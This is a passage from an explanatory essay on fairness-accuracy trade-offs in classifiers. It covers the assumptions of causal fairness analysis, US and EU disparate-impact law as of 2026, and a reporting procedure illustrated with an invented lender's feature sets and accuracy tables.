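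Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that, from a causal viewpoint, fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, which differs from the findings of Rodolfa and colleagues, among others. Much of the difference comes from how fairness is measured. Removing every causal effect leads towards demographic parity, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall.

### What the causal method assumes

The analyst has to supply the causal diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcodes as an example of a confounder, a variable that the protected attribute does not influence. That classification is doubtful if race has affected where people could live. If the analyst reclassified the postcode as a mediator, the disparity that passes through it would count as an indirect effect instead of a spurious one, and a policy that forbids only indirect effects would then forbid it.

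The method also assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded common cause links the variables. The results also depend on which mediators the employer records. In the linear example, an employer with no record of job grades would attribute the whole $2,000 difference to a direct effect of sex. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that their assumptions may limit the method, and suggest calculating a range for each effect when the data cannot determine an exact value. An analyst can also repeat the calculation under each diagram that the parties to a dispute consider plausible. If the ranking of the paths changes, the disagreement about causes matters for the decision.

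### Where a legal case uses the curve

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice affects groups unequally without sufficient justification. Cen and colleagues describe a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, as three steps on an accuracy-fairness plot.

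1. The claimant shows that the practice produces a disparity. This establishes the model's position on the fairness axis.
2. The employer shows *business necessity*, meaning that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal. This usually establishes the position on the performance axis.
3. The claimant shows that a *less discriminatory alternative* exists, which would serve the same goal with a smaller disparity and which the employer could have found without undue hardship.

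Suppose the bank from the first section faced such a case. A claimant who challenged Model 3, which has 80% accuracy and a gap of 15 points, could point to Model 2, which has 83% accuracy and a gap of 14 points. Model 1, with 85% accuracy and a gap of 26 points, is harder to challenge because no other model dominates it. The claimant would have to argue that Model 2's 83% accuracy serves the bank's purpose as well as 85%. Sharma notes an argument that a company need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, however the company defines that objective. If a court accepts this argument, a company can defeat most alternatives by refusing any loss of accuracy.

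Cen and colleagues propose using the distance from the frontier to measure how easily the defendant could have found an alternative. A large distance leaves room for many better models, but it gives little indication of how much work it takes to find one, and some of those models may be unlawful to use.

### Group-blind models and the legal risk of the alternative

Ho and Xiang argue that group-blind models rarely reach the frontier, so blindness is rarely the least restrictive way to achieve a legitimate goal. They support this with the earlier hiring example about computer science courses and with research on models that use the group only in training. The argument is strongest when features mean different things in different groups. In the two-score population, a group-blind model with a 90% proxy comes within a percentage point of the group-aware frontier at zero gap. So even if group-blind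 models rarely reach the frontier, the shortfall can be too small to matter.

Using group membership in a classifier carries a serious legal risk. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave underrepresented minorities 20 points out of 150. Ho and Xiang consider group-specific thresholds functionally the same as such a bonus. Showing that group membership improves accuracy may not be an adequate legal defence. In *Craig v. Boren*, police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and 0.18% of young women, but the Court still rejected a higher drinking age for men.

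Ho and Xiang doubt the usual defences of using race. One is that race is a single input among many, but that was also true in *Gratz*. Another is that the classifier uses group membership only in training, which looks more neutral but can lose accuracy. A developer might also equalise results through proxies such as names. They think this carries less risk, but a court may decide that the proxy replaces race.

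They find stronger support in cases about government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit adjustments for race if the government had a "strong basis in evidence" that it had contributed to the disparity. The size of the adjustment must match the evidence. If a university's preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at a 20-point disadvantage on average, that could justify a 20-point correction. This would give an organisation a reason to choose one point on the frontier over another, which the curve alone cannot provide.

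The same reasoning can count against a group-aware model. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed separate risk scores for men and women because women reoffend less often. Ho and Xiang point out that if courts have been more lenient with women, some of that difference is label bias, and the separate scores would preserve that bias.

They acknowledge that the contracting route has limits. A new company may have no past discrimination of its own to correct, and much inequality comes from institutions other than the one making the decision. They also warned in 2020 that courts might turn further against racial classifications. The Supreme Court's later ban on considering race in college admissions makes that warning more pressing.

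### The law in late 2026

Much of the federal government has stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, but the underlying law differs by field. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) subsequent lending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its own enforcement in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

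| Field | Position on disparate impact |
|---|---|
| Employment | The Supreme Court has recognised claims under Title VII since 1971 |
| Housing and mortgages | The Supreme Court recognised claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The housing department proposed to repeal its own regulation in January 2026 |
| Other credit | The CFPB's rule rejects claims. The Supreme Court has never decided the question |
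| State law | Several states allow claims, including for some credit that the Fair Housing Act does not cover |

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the old and new wording. For about 40 years, the official commentary said that the Act might prohibit a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably achieve "as well". Applying that test to a classifier means checking the frontier for a less disparate model that is at least as accurate. Under the new wording, effective 21 July 2026, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

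The word "advantaging" matters for anyone who wants to reach parity through proxies. A lender that kept the side of the city in its model only to approve more people from group 0 would appear to be using a proxy with that intention. Lenders could previously run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

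The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn it. Two other organisations filed a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in that case, so its account of the rule is partisan, but it quotes the regulation directly. NCLC notes that a borrower could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the credit act if a court rejected the CFPB's reading of the law.

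Lenders are also challenging state rules. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A group-blind frontier could help test that argument. If a lender can narrow its gap by recording rent payments or dropping a poorly justified feature, it has a way to comply without using race. If every group-blind alternative is much less accurate, the industry's argument is stronger.

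EU law calls the nearest equivalent of disparate impact *indirect discrimination*. An organisation can defend a neutral practice if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Plečko and Bareinboim cite legal research on Court of Justice rulings in which a sufficient loss of accuracy helped justify a practice. The accuracy lost by making a classifier fairer could therefore be evidence in a European case too.

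### A reporting procedure

Since people can reasonably disagree about which features may count, a report should show how the curve changes with that choice.

1. Describe the decision, the people in the data and the label. Explain who records the label and whether its errors could affect one group more.
2. Name the fairness measure and the accuracy measure, and explain why the accuracy measure reflects the organisation's goal.
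3. Name the model class, say whether it allows lotteries, and state whether the analyst uses the group in training, in testing or in decisions.
4. Give the reason for including each feature. If the reason depends on a causal claim, state the claim and who disputes it.
5. Sort the features into sets that someone could defend. Train a classifier to predict the group from each whole set, and report how well it does.
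6. Draw one curve per set on the same axes, using the same test people.
7. Mark the floor, the ceiling and a confidence band, and say whether the band holds at each point separately or for the whole curve at once.
8. Mark the current policy and any model that dominates it.

The following report is for an invented lender whose borrowers match the two-score population.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse a personal loan |
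| Test data | 4,000 past borrowers, 2,000 from each group, kept apart from the records used to choose the rules |
| Label | Repaid in full within three years, from the lender's accounts. Refused applicants have no label |
| Measures | Share of correct predictions, and demographic parity gap |
| Model class | Every rule that uses the listed features, including lotteries |
| Group access | In choosing and testing the rules. Only the reference curve uses it in decisions |
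| Score | Permitted, because it predicts repayment equally well in both groups |
| Side of the city | Disputed, because it adds nothing to the prediction of repayment once the score is known |
| 95% margins, at each point separately | 1.1 to 1.5 points for accuracy, and up to 2.8 points for the gap |
| Current policy | 76% accuracy and a 30-point gap. Staff override the score, refusing one in six high scorers and approving one in twelve low scorers |

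The table gives the curves as numbers. The second column shows the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the whole feature set, and the columns after it show the best accuracy at each permitted gap.

| Feature set | AUC for the group | No gap | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points | 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor: same decision for everyone | 0.50 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
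| Score (permitted) | 0.70 | 62% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Score and side of the city (disputed) | 0.94 | 73.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 86% |
| Score and group (reference only) | 1.00 | 74% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 86% |
| Ceiling: perfect knowledge of the label | n/a | 86% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The current policy falls short even of the curve that uses only the score. Approving all high scorers and a random third of low scorers would raise accuracy from 76% to 78% and narrow the gap from 30 points to about 27. Both improvements exceed their 95% margins of error, which are 1.5 and 2.8 points when the two policies are compared on the same people. A claimant could present this policy as a less discriminatory alternative that uses neither the group nor the disputed feature.

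The lender would have a good reply if a bad loan costs it five times as much as a missed good one. With a missed good loan counted as one unit, errors cost about 547 units per 1,000 applicants under the current policy and about 887 under the proposed alternative. But a second alternative, approving two thirds of the high scorers and none of the low scorers, would lower the cost to 460 and also bring the gap to about 27 points. The first alternative approves about 733 of every 1,000 applicants and the second approves 400, so the parties would have to agree on how to measure accuracy before they could agree on which alternative the lender should have adopted.
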